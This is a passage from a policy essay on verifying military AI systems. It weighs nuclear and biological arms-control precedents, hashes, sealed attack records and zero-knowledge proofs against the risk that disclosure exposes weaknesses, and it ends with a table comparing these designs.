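Two of Baker's findings are encouraging for military AI. Secrecy did not rule out verification, since the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted visits to their medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. A modest start, such as depositing hashes with an intermediary, might therefore be more useful than it first appears.

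Nuclear inspection methods transfer less well to AI, because nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

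Software can also be copied and changed after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can account for plutonium by adding up what a country has produced, subtracting what it has used and looking for the rest. They cannot do this for a target recogniser, because an army can copy it onto a thousand munitions in an afternoon. Altmann points out that even if inspectors read a weapon's control software and found no autonomous attack mode, the owner could quickly upload a version that had one.

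Baker is optimistic about checking a different activity, the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limits on computing power for military AI too, on the hypothesis that more computing power means more risk, and they call for research to test this. Such limits would be hard to enforce for small models like those on Ukrainian drones, because an army could train similar ones with a modest set of chips that no inspector would notice.

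Biological weapons may be a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of formal verification for biological weapons on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All of this applies to AI, and software is even easier to move than a bacterial culture. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

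An army can change a weapon's software at any time, so a check of the weapon's capabilities can go out of date. Sealed records avoid part of this problem because they are used to check past events instead. Once another party holds the code that seals a record, the army cannot change the record of an operator's command without being detected.

### The risk of exposing weaknesses

Security officials have a serious objection to most of these designs. A trial report describes the conditions under which a weapon fails, and an enemy who reads it can create those conditions. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the broader criticism that revealing vulnerabilities can make conflict more likely.

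The objection is stronger for AI than for most equipment. If an enemy learned that a tarpaulin over the turret made the munition misclassify tanks as lorries, covering each tank would cost a few euros and would work against every munition with that software. Correcting the fault could take months of retraining and testing. Worse, an enemy could make civilian vehicles look military to the software and then blame the army that attacked them.

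Supporters of openness can reply that most of the designs do not need this information. Visiting officials can assess a procedure without seeing a trial report, and an intermediary can hold hashes without learning anything from them. Altmann's delay protects current operations, although it helps less if next year's software has the same weakness as this year's.

A defence ministry could use zero-knowledge proofs to disclose a system's error rate without disclosing what causes the errors, but the tests would need careful rules. An auditor who could test an image-recognition system one image at a time would soon learn which disguises fool it. A minimum of 300 images per test would not be enough, because the auditor could run the test twice, changing one image in between, and see whether the score moved. The ministry would also have to limit the number of tests.

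Secrecy may also protect less than officials hope. Once an army uses a munition in war, the enemy will recover some that failed to explode and can study how they behave. The enemy may then know about a weakness that the country's own legislators and allies do not. This argument is weaker for weapons that no army has used, and it does not justify revealing a fault early.

Fujimoto and Benz answer that all sides must compromise because the danger from unchecked military AI is too great. A government that believes openness would make it lose a war is unlikely to be persuaded. The objection seems to justify withholding raw trial data and the exact conditions of failure from rivals, but it does not justify refusing to undergo a peer review or deposit a hash. It is also a weak argument against sealed records that a trusted body opens a year later.

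### The designs compared

| Design | Origin | What it would establish | What it would expose | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Builds on the exchange mechanism that Sanders and Cavdarski suggest | Whether a review procedure exists and people use it | Internal procedures, perhaps one anonymised opinion | Expert meetings; peer review under the anti-corruption convention |
| Joint review | Extends the Dutch use of other governments' assessments | Whether several buyers' tests and lawyers agree | Test data, to other buyers | Some sharing between seller and buyer |
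| Expert panel or treaty body | Gubrud and Altmann; Altmann | Answers to agreed questions about a weapon or incident | The file, to a few experts | Bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Observed tests | Altmann, for exercises and bases | How a weapon performed on the day | Performance against the chosen targets | Observation of exercises in Europe |
| Tiered disclosure | Related to Marijan's layered commitments | Little, unless someone with fuller access vouches for the summary | Different details to each audience | Closed committees and classified annexes |
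| Lodged hash | Adapted from Gubrud and Altmann | That a file has not changed since a given date | Almost nothing until the state opens the file | The technique is in everyday use |
| Sealed attack records | Gubrud and Altmann | That an operator gave the command for an attack | Details of past attacks, after a delay | Armies record attacks but do not lodge codes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test | South and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | That a locked model achieved a given score | The score and usually the architecture | Prototypes for commercial AI |
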